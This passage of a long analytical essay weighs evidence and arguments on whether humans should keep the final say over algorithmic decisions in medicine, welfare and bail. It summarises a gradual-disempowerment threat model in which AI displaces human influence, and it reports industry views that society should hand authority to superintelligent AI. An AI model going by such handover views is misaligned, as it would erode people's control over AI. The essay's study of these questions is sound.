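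Four of the five models beat the average physician, and all five combined beat 85% of physicians on the cases those physicians had solved. Adding a single physician still improved every model, and groups of several physicians and AI did best. The best model left the correct diagnosis off its list in 34% of cases and the worst in 54%. When a model missed the correct diagnosis, an individual physician had listed it 30% to 38% of the time, most often in first place. The models agreed with each other more than with the physicians, especially when they were wrong. The coding system contains over 83,000 disorders, so wrong answers tend to differ from one another, and combining answers favors the correct one. Yes-or-no decisions such as bail lack this advantage, because two judges who are both wrong must have given the same answer.

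The platform's editors choose cases partly for their teaching value, which may leave out both the hardest and the most routine patients. Zöller and colleagues therefore treat the improvement as an upper limit on what clinics could expect. The models they tested are also far weaker than those of late 2026, and adding physicians helped the best of them least, as expected from the nurse example. More recent work suggests that people and AI still make different errors, but that it is hard to use this to improve accuracy. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), committees of people judged items on AI safety correctly 62.5% of the time and a recent model 65.3%. Always picking the correct judgment when the two disagreed would have scored more than ten percentage points higher than either alone. The researchers' methods for choosing between them did little better than the better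 of the two.

### Independent judgments and the final say

Stefan Herzog, a co-author of the Max Planck study, says in the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* that it is "not about replacing humans with machines." Yet the decisions came from a fixed scoring rule that used the physicians' diagnoses as inputs. None of the physicians saw a model's answer or could overrule the scores. Meehl, who let formulas include clinicians' ratings, would not have objected to this method. The study strongly supports continuing to ask doctors what they think, but it doesn't test what happens when one doctor sees the AI's answer and then decides.

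Some of the same researchers have since compared the two arrangements. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a procedure in which a person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, that is the decision. If they disagree, a second person, who also judges without the AI's help, breaks the tie. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, each person is right 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The procedure is then right in 82.6% of cases:

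- person and AI both right: 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%
- first person right, AI wrong, second person right: 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 9.8%
- first person wrong, AI right, second person right: 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 16.8%

Because the procedure gives every judge an equal vote, it beats this AI working alone only if people are right more than two-thirds of the time.

Berger and colleagues simulated the procedure on ten existing datasets, with over 41,000 judgments on skin cancer, colonoscopy, fake videos, rearrest and other subjects. In all ten, the procedure was more accurate than giving people AI advice and the final say, by about 4.5 points overall. The difference arose in cases where the person and the AI disagreed. When the AI was right and the person's first answer was wrong, people with the final say switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time, while independent tiebreakers sided with the AI 71% of the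 time. When the AI was wrong and the person's first answer was right, people with the final say kept their answer 80% of the time, while tiebreakers sided with the person only 47% of the time. But the AI was right in 77% of all cases, so that advantage seldom mattered.

These figures also allow a rough comparison of both arrangements with the AI alone. People disagreed with a correct AI answer in 21% of all cases and with a wrong one in 13%. Assuming that people who already agreed with the AI kept their answers, those with the final say overrode it in about 24% of cases and were right to do so in about 43% of those, which lowers accuracy by 3 or 4 points compared with the AI alone. The tiebreakers departed from the AI in about 12% of cases and were right in half of them, which leaves accuracy unchanged. Keeping the judgments independent therefore avoided the loss from giving people the final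 say, but averaged over these tasks it did little more than match the AI. It also required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

### Insurance against unusual failures

The same 1% error rate can come from scattered mistakes, from an algorithm being wrong about nearly everyone with one rare condition, or from a software update that broke an algorithm that had worked perfectly. Defenders of human involvement think a person would notice the strange cases. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary in a radiology journal, lists "judgment in unprecedented cases" among the things people can provide and machines cannot. But it accepts full autonomy for low-risk, high-volume work such as reporting normal chest X-rays.

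Giving a person the final say as insurance against unusual failures lowers accuracy on ordinary cases. Suppose it adds one ordinary error per hundred cases, or 1,000 in 100,000, and the algorithm fails in some unusual way in 100 of those 100,000 cases, of which the person catches half. For the 50 failures prevented to outweigh the 1,000 errors added, an unusual failure must do more than 20 times as much harm as an ordinary error. It could if the ordinary errors are needless blood tests and the unusual failures are missed heart attacks.

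To show that human review is worth having as insurance against an algorithm's failures, researchers would need to know how common and how harmful the failures are, how many of them people catch, and how often people intervene when nothing is wrong. An ordinary trial can't settle this, because a failure that occurs in one case in a thousand would probably not appear among 500 patients. Researchers have to plant errors, study real breakdowns, or test the system on patients unlike those it learned from. They also have to compare human review with the algorithm alone on the same cases, and preferably with cheaper safeguards such as regular audits.

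*When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a 2023 study, led by Sarah Jabbour, that deliberately showed 457 US clinicians systematically biased AI predictions about patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians' accuracy was 11.3 percentage points lower than when they worked unaided, and showing them which parts of the X-ray the model had used did little to help. Because the comparison is with clinicians working alone, they may still have corrected many of the AI's errors. But they accepted some that they would have avoided without seeing its answer, so a doctor who reads the AI's output first is a less reliable safeguard against its errors than one who doesn't.

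People in Berger's datasets resisted 80% of wrong advice, which looks more encouraging, but they also rejected 66% of the correct advice that contradicted them. Much of their protection therefore came from a general reluctance to change their minds. The 80% figure also counts only cases that people had already got right by themselves, so it excludes those where the person and the AI had reached the same wrong answer.

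Doctors won't necessarily be able to correct the AI's mistakes on rare diseases. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), unaided doctors did worst on the rarest diseases, those with an incidence below 0.001%, and the AI's help improved their diagnoses most on those diseases. Doctors in the study also sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis for the AI's incorrect one.

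Algorithms become harder to monitor as they become more accurate. Wachter, the doctor who answered the *JAMA* essay, describes the problem in Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), citing a question from the Stanford legal scholar Michelle Mello. If the AI "was right the last 20 times", a doctor learns to trust it, and is then the one who gets sued when it is wrong. Automation bias is the researchers' term for accepting an automated recommendation without enough checking. A systematic failure may also be easier to see in the totals than in any single patient. Someone who notices that a screening program has recalled twice as many women as usual this week can have the algorithm switched off, without having made the final decision in any of those women's cases.

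### What doctors' organisations defend

The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, takes the firmest position. It holds that AI "should be limited to a supportive role in clinical decision-making", a view that *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* quotes and disputes. The college makes no exception for diagnosis. If its position became law, doctors would have the final say over every clinical decision.

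The American Medical Association takes a less definite position. In *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), it writes, "The objective is not to preserve every task physicians perform today." In its view, AI can identify patterns and support decisions, while physicians balance competing risks and fit the decision to the patient's circumstances and goals. The association's chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that performing a diagnostic test is not in itself the practice of medicine. The association also relies on the insurance argument, because it expects physicians to step in when technology fails an individual patient and to keep enough independent expertise to do so. It offers no measurements of how often they succeed. The association speaks for a profession whose work is at stake, so its position deserves the same scrutiny as that of the investors among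 the *JAMA* authors.

Writing in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the physicians Parsons and Rodman accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). They would still leave treatment decisions to clinicians, however accurate AI becomes, because clinicians can weigh a patient's circumstances, accept the risk and answer for the outcome.

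### Wachter and the *JAMA* authors

Wachter expects the best care to come from doctors aided by AI, and has called care by AI alone medicine's "economy class". In his reply to the *JAMA* essay, "On Straw Men and Doormen" (2026), he agrees that AI will often do better, but limits this to cases where it receives "a curated set of facts". He admits that doctors may sometimes get in the way in those cases.

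Wachter's reservation is that patients usually don't know which details matter, so a doctor has to draw them out by asking. He cites an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described the case to it than when it received a written clinical summary. In a reply that Wachter published in September 2026, Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the laypeople were describing somebody else's case. One of them turned "the worst headache of their life" into a "bad headache". Emanuel and Baker-Butler argue that a real patient would have described the headache properly.

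That is a fair criticism of the study, but it only partly answers Wachter's point. Someone with a terrible headache will say how bad it is but may not think to mention a new medicine. Emanuel and Baker-Butler have better evidence in AMIE, a conversational system from Google. Expert physicians rated AMIE favourably 97% of the time for how it drew out the main complaint, compared with 50% for doctors, and 68% of the time for its questions about medication, compared with 45%. However, the patients were actors, and the conversations took place in text, which most doctors aren't used to. The study of 461 real visits is more persuasive because the AI questioned patients itself before recommending treatment. Wachter now agrees that AI will eventually learn to turn a messy real case into an accurate summary, so on diagnosis the two sides disagree mainly about when that will happen.

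They disagree more deeply about the rest of a doctor's work. The doorman in Wachter's title stands for a job that looks simpler than it is. A hotel may discover what else its doorman did only after it installs automatic doors. Wachter expects patients to keep valuing the other things doctors do as AI improves, though he allows that reasonable people can disagree about how much of medicine these make up. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that doctors' mistakes, unlike a doorman's, can kill people. They cite studies in which 15% to 35% of older people living at home had prescriptions for drugs considered inappropriate at their age.

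The answer is a reason not to let doctors overrule a more accurate system on prescriptions, but it doesn't show that their other work is worthless or that a machine could do it. However, doctors can explain a diagnosis, comfort a frightened patient or persuade someone to take their tablets without being able to overrule the AI. Wachter's argument is therefore a better reason to keep employing doctors than to give them the final say over diagnosis. It would be harder to justify one without the other if patients trusted only a doctor who could change the plan, but neither side offers evidence on that.

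## The case that human decisions matter apart from their results

Wachter defends doctors by what they do for patients, so the defence would no longer hold if an AI someday did all of it better. Some people would still want humans to decide, because they believe that people who stop deciding lose something they call agency, autonomy or control, and that better results don't make up for the loss. Accuracy figures can't refute this view, because someone can accept all of them and still hold it.

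### The argument in premises

The argument needs three premises:

1. Authorship has value of its own. It is good for people to be the authors of what happens in their lives, or of what others do in their name, over and above how well things turn out.
2. A decision mandate secures that authorship.
3. For some decisions, the value of authorship is greater than what the mandate loses in results.

If all three are true of some kind of decision, a mandate is justified there even though the algorithm is more accurate.

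A person is the author of an outcome, in this sense, if it happened because they weighed the reasons and chose it, and a different choice would have changed it. Someone who signs whatever the software prints is not an author, even if the law requires the signature. Researchers can therefore study whether mandates lead people to make decisions or only to sign them. They can also partly test whether authorship is worth the loss from less accurate decisions, by measuring that loss and finding out what people would give up to be the ones who decide.

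The claim that making one's own decisions has value apart from the results is a philosophical one. Suppose a program could choose people's spouses, and the marriages it arranged were happier and lasted longer than the ones people arranged for themselves. Many people would welcome its suggestions but still refuse to let it decide. A sceptic can answer that they may doubt the program works, or expect to resent a spouse they didn't pick, and that resentment is itself a bad result. To isolate the value of deciding for oneself, we have to hold all of that fixed, including how people will feel afterwards, and ask whether anything is still missing. Many people would still say yes, though with less confidence, and it's hard to know how far they have set these other reasons aside.

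People also often give up decisions without feeling diminished, as airline passengers do when they leave the landing to the pilots. This suggests that authorship doesn't require making every decision yourself. Someone who willingly hands over a decision, roughly understands what they are handing over and can take it back is still the author of the arrangement. But a law that forbids people to hand a decision to software removes one of their choices, so anyone who values authorship has a reason to be wary of such laws as well as a reason to support them.

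The value of having a person decide must also depend on the decision. Choosing a spouse shapes a person's life in a way that sorting spam doesn't. Reading a mammogram is closer to sorting spam in this respect, though much more is at stake, because it means finding out whether a shadow is a tumour. Nobody wants that to be a matter of choice, though a patient may well want to decide what to do about it.

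### The doctor, the patient and the public

A phrase like "human control" leaves open which human is in control. A rule about medical decisions can affect the agency of the professional who decides, the patient, and the public, which governs itself partly by making such rules. Protecting one party's agency can restrict another's.

Suppose a hospital's AI misses 10 of every 100 cancers, and its radiologists miss 14 when they see the AI's reading and have the final say. If the law gives radiologists the final say, the hospital has to refuse a patient who learns this and asks for the AI's reading alone. The law then protects the radiologist's authority over the diagnosis by overruling the patient's choice about her own care, and she bears the extra risk. A patient's agency depends on being able to choose between the AI and a radiologist, so compulsory automation would be no better for a patient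 who wanted a radiologist.

Now suppose that she has a small, slow-growing tumour and must choose between surgery and regular check-ups. An algorithm estimates a 5% chance that the tumour will spread, but her doctor overrides the estimate and tells her 15%. If the algorithm was right, the doctor's override has left her with less control over her life, because she may choose an operation that she would have declined had she known the real risk.

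The law professor Thomas Smith draws a related distinction between deciding for oneself and deciding for others, in an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026). People deciding their own affairs may weigh for themselves the value of taking part. When an official decides for others, the reason for keeping a human is that the affected person has a claim to a decision by an answerable office. That claim, Smith writes, "belongs to the litigant, not the judge." If so, a judge's or a doctor's wish to go on deciding can't by itself justify requiring human decisions, just as we wouldn't let a surgeon use a riskier technique because it was more fulfilling. Professionals do lose something when software takes over the most skilled part of their work, and an employer ought to care about that.

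The public's agency differs from an individual's because a public mostly decides in advance and in general. If a legislature fixes the level of risk above which courts should detain a defendant, a judge who substitutes another level replaces the public's decision with a personal one. So a public can sometimes govern itself better by having officials or software apply its rules exactly. It can also decide against an accurate algorithm. Huq (2020) recounts in *A Right to a Human Decision* that in 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, under pressure from the community, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and went back to human decisions, which found them at a far lower rate. If authorship has value, residents who got their way gained something. But households whose bad pipes the tool would have found sooner were worse off, and they weren't necessarily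 the ones who had objected to it.

### Dignity, answerability and fair procedure

People who defend human decisions often conflate agency with other values. Huq retells a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil that helps to separate them. An automated background check mistakenly flagged Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, so she didn't get federal housing assistance. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into the result.

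The mistake itself is a matter of accuracy, while fair procedure concerns whether Taylor could see the evidence against her, reply to it and have somebody reconsider. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for such an individual right, modelled on due process, the American constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Answerability concerns whether some person or office has to justify the refusal and take the consequences if it was wrong. Smith's judge is answerable only if the judge adopts the machine's analysis as the court's own rather than merely signing it.

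Dignity concerns how a decision treats the person it is about. A person might reasonably object to being handled as a row in a database, even if the row is correct. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, and that those who want to replace flawed human judgment with machines don't take enough account of them.

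Finally, agency is how much say Taylor has over her own life. She would have had little say over this decision whether a program or an official made it, but getting the housing would have given her a good deal more control over where and how she lived. A correct decision may therefore give someone in her position more agency than a human decision would.

An official can be contemptuous, refuse to listen and never have to explain a decision. An agency that lets software decide can still have to defend each refusal in court, and the software can show applicants the evidence and accept corrections. Defenders of mandates must therefore show not only that answerability or fair procedure matters, but also that only a person with the final say can provide it. Criminal punishment may require such a person. On one common view, a sentence condemns the offender as well as preventing further crimes,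 and only other members of the community can condemn somebody. If that is right, a machine could predict reoffending perfectly and still be unable to pass sentence. The argument wouldn't extend to mammograms or loans, because neither reading a mammogram nor refusing a loan condemns anybody.

In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) examines the reasons people give for the right in Article 22 of the GDPR, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that the right "has failed on all counts." But Adam-Prassl proposes replacing it with other legal mechanisms to foster human agency. So someone can believe that agency matters a great deal and still think that mandates are a poor way to protect it.

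### Huq's doubts

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, makes the most thorough case against a general right to a human decision. He writes about decisions that governments make in large numbers, with enough past data to support good predictions. That covers welfare claims, public hiring, bail and parts of sentencing, but leaves out much of what courts decide at trial.

Huq asks what counts as a machine decision, since people choose every algorithm's design and the data it learns from. A right to a human decision would require a person to be involved at a particular time, when the system acts on an individual case. This is a problem for the argument from authorship, because if the people who set up a welfare algorithm weighed the reasons and chose the rule, the results already have human authors. A defender has to explain why authorship at the moment of the decision matters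 more. One plausible answer is that only someone who looks at a person's file can respond to that person, but this is closer to an argument from dignity or fair procedure than from agency.

Huq then tests four possible justifications:

- human decisions might be more accurate across the population
- individuals have an interest in taking part and in giving and receiving reasons
- a machine's decision might be insufficiently reasoned or tailored to the individual
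- machine decisions might harm society more widely, especially by shifting power

Huq thinks none of these arguments supports a general right to a human decision. He says individuals should instead have a right, enforceable in court, to "a well-calibrated machine decision" that meets standards of due process, privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes this as a right to better decisions from either humans or machines, and suggests that people's preference for human decisions may fade with time. If human authorship mattered only because people want it, it would matter less as that preference faded. Those who think it is valuable in itself would say the loss remained but people had stopped noticing it.

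Huq's conclusion that no justification works everywhere leaves open that one works for particular decisions, such as sentencing or taking a child from its parents. Huq would also keep machines out of decisions that involve ethical or otherwise morally charged judgments, and out of those where nothing measurable reflects what is being decided, such as decisions about a job in which nobody can score performance. Those exceptions could be large. Bail raises the moral question of how much risk to the public justifies jailing someone who hasn't been convicted, yet Huq thinks machines could make bail decisions. Huq and a defender of mandates may therefore disagree about whether a rule can settle that question beforehand or whether it comes up again with each defendant.

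### Rule by algorithm

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher focuses more on systems of government than on single decisions. He uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind public decisions, and so structure what the people inside the system can do, though officials may still be present. Danaher argues that legitimate public decision-making must let people take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms reduces the scope for both. This reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy that gives a government the right to coerce people.

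Amazon's warehouses illustrate the loss of understanding. An algorithm assigns each item to any free shelf space, so unrelated products lie side by side. The method is efficient and everybody knows its purpose, but workers can't find anything unless the system directs them. Danaher thinks public decisions could become just as hard to understand, with more at stake. Besides knowing that a tax system identifies likely evaders, citizens would have to be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses, though not every technical detail. Trade secrets and official secrecy make such scrutiny difficult, as do machine learning, which produces rules that nobody wrote down, and the habit of building each system on top of others. If programmers were the only people who understood the result, the public would be ruled by experts, which Danaher considers illegitimate for much the same reason.

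Human officials often fail to meet this demanding standard, since nobody can inspect a judge's mind. Huq points out that the law relies instead on questioning people and examining records afterwards, and that specialists can investigate software in comparable ways. A fair test would compare an algorithm with the officials it replaces rather than with an ideal of full transparency.

Danaher gives a serious reason to value the public's role in governing itself, but doesn't conclude that governments should give up algorithms. Algorithms already predict better than experts in some fields, and might be less prone to officials' implicit biases if designers are careful, so resisting them has a moral downside too. Danaher thinks both the procedure and its results contribute to legitimacy, so the question is how much of one to give up for the other. Danaher also doesn't expect human review to restore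 the public's role on its own, because an official who can't interpret a system's reasons is badly placed to second-guess them.

Many harmless steps might also add up to a harmful total. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state even without a sudden leap in AI or a hostile machine. These systems have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people. A government that depends on citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers has to keep them reasonably willing. That pressure weakens as AI replaces them, but each replacement may still make sense for whoever makes it, and any company or country that holds back loses out to competitors.

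Smith describes a similar process within a single career. Deferring to advice that is reliably better is often rational, but someone who does it for years may lose the capacity to judge. Institutions speed this up when they ask for a justification only from people who depart from the advice. Telling people to be braver won't help, because each act of deference was sound.

If this is right, adding up costs and benefits one decision at a time will miss the cumulative loss of human influence. A hospital that automates its mammograms barely reduces that influence, just as one car barely warms the climate. But Kulveit and colleagues fear an existential catastrophe, which is a result, so most of their argument isn't about the value of authorship apart from results. Their argument is also a forecast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this type and identifies uninterrupted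 progress in AI as a shared assumption. The forecast also doesn't establish which decisions people ought to keep. Requiring a radiologist's signature preserves some demand for radiologists, but influence over an economy or a state probably depends more on who owns the systems, who sets their aims and who can replace those in charge.

### What people pay to decide for themselves

Economists have tried to test whether people value making a decision apart from its results. This is difficult because people usually keep a decision in the expectation that they will get a better result by making it themselves. Experimenters have to remove that reason and see whether people still choose to decide.

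In *The Control Premium* (2014), Owens, Grossman and Fackler let participants bet on a quiz. Each participant chose whether to be paid if they answered a question correctly themselves or if a partner answered one correctly. Participants separately estimated how likely each was to be right. To maximize their expected earnings based on those estimates, they would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of decisions, but they did so in 64.9%. The average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of expected earnings from the bets to stay in control. Ordinary overconfidence doesn't explain the gap, because participants' own estimates would already include it.

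Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, used a two-player game. One player, the principal, starts with the right to decide and may pass it to the other, the agent. Whoever decides picks a project and how much effort to put into it. Effort costs that player money but raises the chance of success, and the outcome affects both players' pay. The principal states the minimum effort they would require from the agent to give up the right. At that level, the principal should be indifferent between deciding and delegating.

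The researchers later asked the principals to put a cash value on some lotteries. Unknown to the principals, these lotteries had the same odds and the same payments to both players as the two options in the game, which were keeping the right to decide or delegating it at the lowest effort the principal would accept. Nobody decides anything in a lottery, so a principal who had cared only about the payments would have valued the two matching lotteries equally. On average, the principals valued the lottery that matched delegation about 17% more. A principal who could expect something worth 100 francs from deciding therefore kept the right until delegating was worth about 117. A large majority valued the right to decide beyond what it earned them. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2023) replicated the experiment and report that they confirmed the results for individuals "with remarkable accuracy",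 and that teams on the whole valued the right as much as individuals did.

These experiments are good evidence that many people want to decide for themselves and will pay to do so. A defender of authorship would expect this preference, but the experiments don't show that people are right to have it. They are also seriously limited as evidence for decision mandates, because the participants who kept control paid for it with their own money. When a radiologist keeps the final say, the patient faces the higher chance of a missed cancer.

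Bartling and colleagues' game comes a little closer to authority over others, because the principal's choice also affects the agent's pay. They suggest that their result may help explain why managers value power. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) reports later experiments in France and Japan designed to separate the possible motives. Participants in both countries valued control, and the only significant motive was self-reliance, the wish to have one's fortunes depend on oneself. The desires for power and for independence from others were not significant. A rule that gives a doctor the final say does not satisfy a patient's wish for self-reliance, since someone or something else makes the diagnosis either way.

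The percentages don't transfer to medicine or the courts. Someone who gives up a tenth of a small prize to bet on themselves may not accept a tenth more risk of dying, and in both experiments the alternative to deciding was another person, not an algorithm. A more relevant experiment would have participants make a decision that affects only someone else, with a more accurate algorithm available. It would measure how much of the affected person's money participants would give up to keep the decision, and how much the affected person would pay to have a human make it. If the two amounts differed widely, the affected person's would be the better guide to whether a mandate is worth the lost accuracy.

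### The dispute of November 2026

In late 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies began arguing publicly about human agency. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported on 25 November that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions, but also quoted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who in February had spoken of wanting to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Like Emanuel and Baker-Butler, those who hold this view draw a comparison with self-driving cars. They think refusing a demonstrably safer system is irrational and perhaps wrong.

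Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went further and called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

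Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that gains in efficiency or security would never justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control for commercial and political advantage while building much the same products. These companies' statements are weak evidence of what they would do, because all of them sell automation and Mills reports that some AI leaders worry privately that talk of handing over decisions feeds a public backlash.

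Amodei is closer to the critics on the principle than the headlines suggest. According to Mills, he has also said that people will often want "to stay in charge" of a decision that AI would make better. In saying so, he accepts that making a decision oneself has value of its own, and that this value can outweigh a worse result. The remaining dispute is over which cases these are.

Others doubt that anybody will get to choose. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience that the industry has a "silent consensus" that machines will displace humans as the driving force in society. People share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable rather than good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes someone at a large AI lab who spoke the same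 way about rule by a benevolent AI, which was the only outcome he could foresee, though not the one he preferred. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) applies Amodei's own standard, that AI should answer to democratic processes, to the whole industry. It argues that "no one voted for" companies to build machines to replace people, and that the public should have a say in whether they do.

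On the day OpenAI published its statement, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said nations must agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wants to make this principle the core of an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Under its four proposed guardrails, people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

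Burnham's main reason is safety, especially the danger of AI improving itself in ways people can't understand or control, so his case is mostly about results. He also said that elected governments should shape the future of AI, which is a claim about the public's agency. Neither reason requires a doctor to approve each diagnosis. A health service could let AI read scans unsupervised and still satisfy the guardrails if outside experts checked the system and somebody could tell when it was failing and switch it off.

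Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task doesn't settle every case either, because some decisions do both. An algorithm that reads a scan is completing a task. An algorithm that decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail also completes a task, faster and more consistently than any court can, but it exercises one of the state's gravest powers over a person who hasn't been convicted.

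## Evidence from bail, parole and violence risk decisions

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The law treats this decision as a prediction, and most states tell judges to consider whether the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime. New York, the setting of the best-known study of bail, told them to consider only the risk of a missed court date. A bail judge therefore has few other lawful aims that could justify departing from a good forecast, whereas a sentencing judge may also weigh retribution and deterrence.

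### Outcomes that nobody sees

Forecasts are hard to evaluate because the judges' decisions determine which outcomes can be observed. Researchers can see whether a released defendant returns to court, but not what a jailed defendant would have done if released. This is called the selective labels problem, and it also limited Burgess's parole study.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical written records. The judge releases 80, and 16 of them (20%) miss court. An algorithm that uses only those records would release all 100, and a researcher might estimate its failure rate at 20% by assuming that the other 20 defendants would have missed court at the same rate. But the judge may have jailed those 20 because they talked about leaving the state. If half of them would have missed court, the algorithm's true failure rate is 26%, and the judge was right to be cautious.

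The way courts assign cases partly solves this problem. In many courts a case goes to whichever judge is on duty, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants on average. If one judge releases 90 in 100 and another releases 80, the stricter judge in effect jails ten more people from a pool like the one the lenient judge released. The outcomes of the defendants the lenient judge released are on record, so researchers can check whether the stricter judge picked the ten who were most likely to fail, and whether an algorithm would have picked better.

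### A simulated algorithm in New York

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) made this comparison using the records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a machine-learning model on facts available to the judges, such as the current charge and the defendant's criminal record, and tested it on cases not used in training. "Crime" in their New York results means a missed court date.

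Stricter judges jailed 13 percentage points more of their defendants than the most lenient fifth of judges did, and reduced crime by 18.7%. If they had jailed people in order of predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction by jailing only 6.3 points more, or a 32.9% reduction by jailing the full 13 points more. Instead, they jailed some lower-risk defendants while releasing riskier ones. The second most lenient fifth of judges could have drawn all their additional detainees from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but drew only a third from that group.

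The study's headline figures come from a simulation in which the algorithm ranks every defendant and some people whom judges jailed go free. Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate what those people would have done from the behavior of similar defendants whom judges had released. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, gives the figures from the version published in 2018. The algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% at the same jailing rate, or jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime, while also reducing racial disparities. The results changed little under fairly extreme assumptions about what judges might have noticed that isn't in the data. The comparison between lenient and strict judges is still stronger evidence, because it doesn't rely on estimates of what jailed people would have done.

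The judges in the data never saw the model's predictions, so these figures measure the accuracy gap between judges and the model, not what is lost when judges see the predictions and still make the final decision. Kleinberg and colleagues expected courts to use such a model only as an aid, and left open how far judges would follow it. Their model is also more sophisticated than the tools most courts have. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, most risk tools in use still rely on older statistical methods, and a review of six pretrial tools found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73.

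Kleinberg and colleagues also looked for signs that judges had useful private information. They trained a second model to predict the judges' own decisions from the recorded facts, then simulated releasing defendants in order of their predicted chance of release, starting with the highest. This "predicted judge" keeps the judges' general habits but removes whatever made them treat similar-looking cases differently. It did much better than the real judges. If the judges' unrecorded impressions had been helpful on balance, removing them should have made the decisions worse.

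According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the New York data with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes about risk. Letting an algorithm decide only where judges make such mistakes was clearly an improvement, but whether it should decide every case depended on how one weighs the harm of jailing people against the harm of crime.

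### Judges who can override the score

Judges who receive a recommendation often reject it. The Data Collaborative for Justice's *Release Assessment Report* (2025) covers 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023 in New York City, where judges receive recommendations from a tool called the Release Assessment. The tool recommended unconditional release for nearly 80% of people charged with felonies. Judges followed that advice about half the time in nonviolent felony cases and less than a third of the time in violent ones, according to Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025). To tell whether these overrides were wise, we need to know how the released defendants behaved and how the jailed ones would have behaved if released.

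*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) comes closest to measuring what is lost by giving judges the final say in a real court. It covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of rearrest. It recommended jail for the 16% of defendants with the highest rearrest score. Judges saw the scores, the recommendation and a report with further details, and could override the recommendation for any reason. They released 54% of the defendants recommended for jail and jailed 12% of those recommended for release.

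A judge may agree with the algorithm about who is riskier but still override it because its cut-off seems too strict or too lenient. To avoid counting that as a mistake, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 85% of defendants, they check whether those people commit more misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) than the 85% whom the algorithm scores as safest.

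Some of that safest 85% were in jail, so their outcomes are missing. The researchers estimated them from the differences between judges. Among defendants below a given risk score, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people that judge released, and extended the line to the point where a judge would release everyone. Because the court's shifts assigned cases almost at random, the misconduct rate at that point is an estimate for the whole group. Many judges released nearly everyone at the lower scores, so they didn't have to extend the line far. Without this method, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumes that all the jailed defendants would have behaved or that none would.

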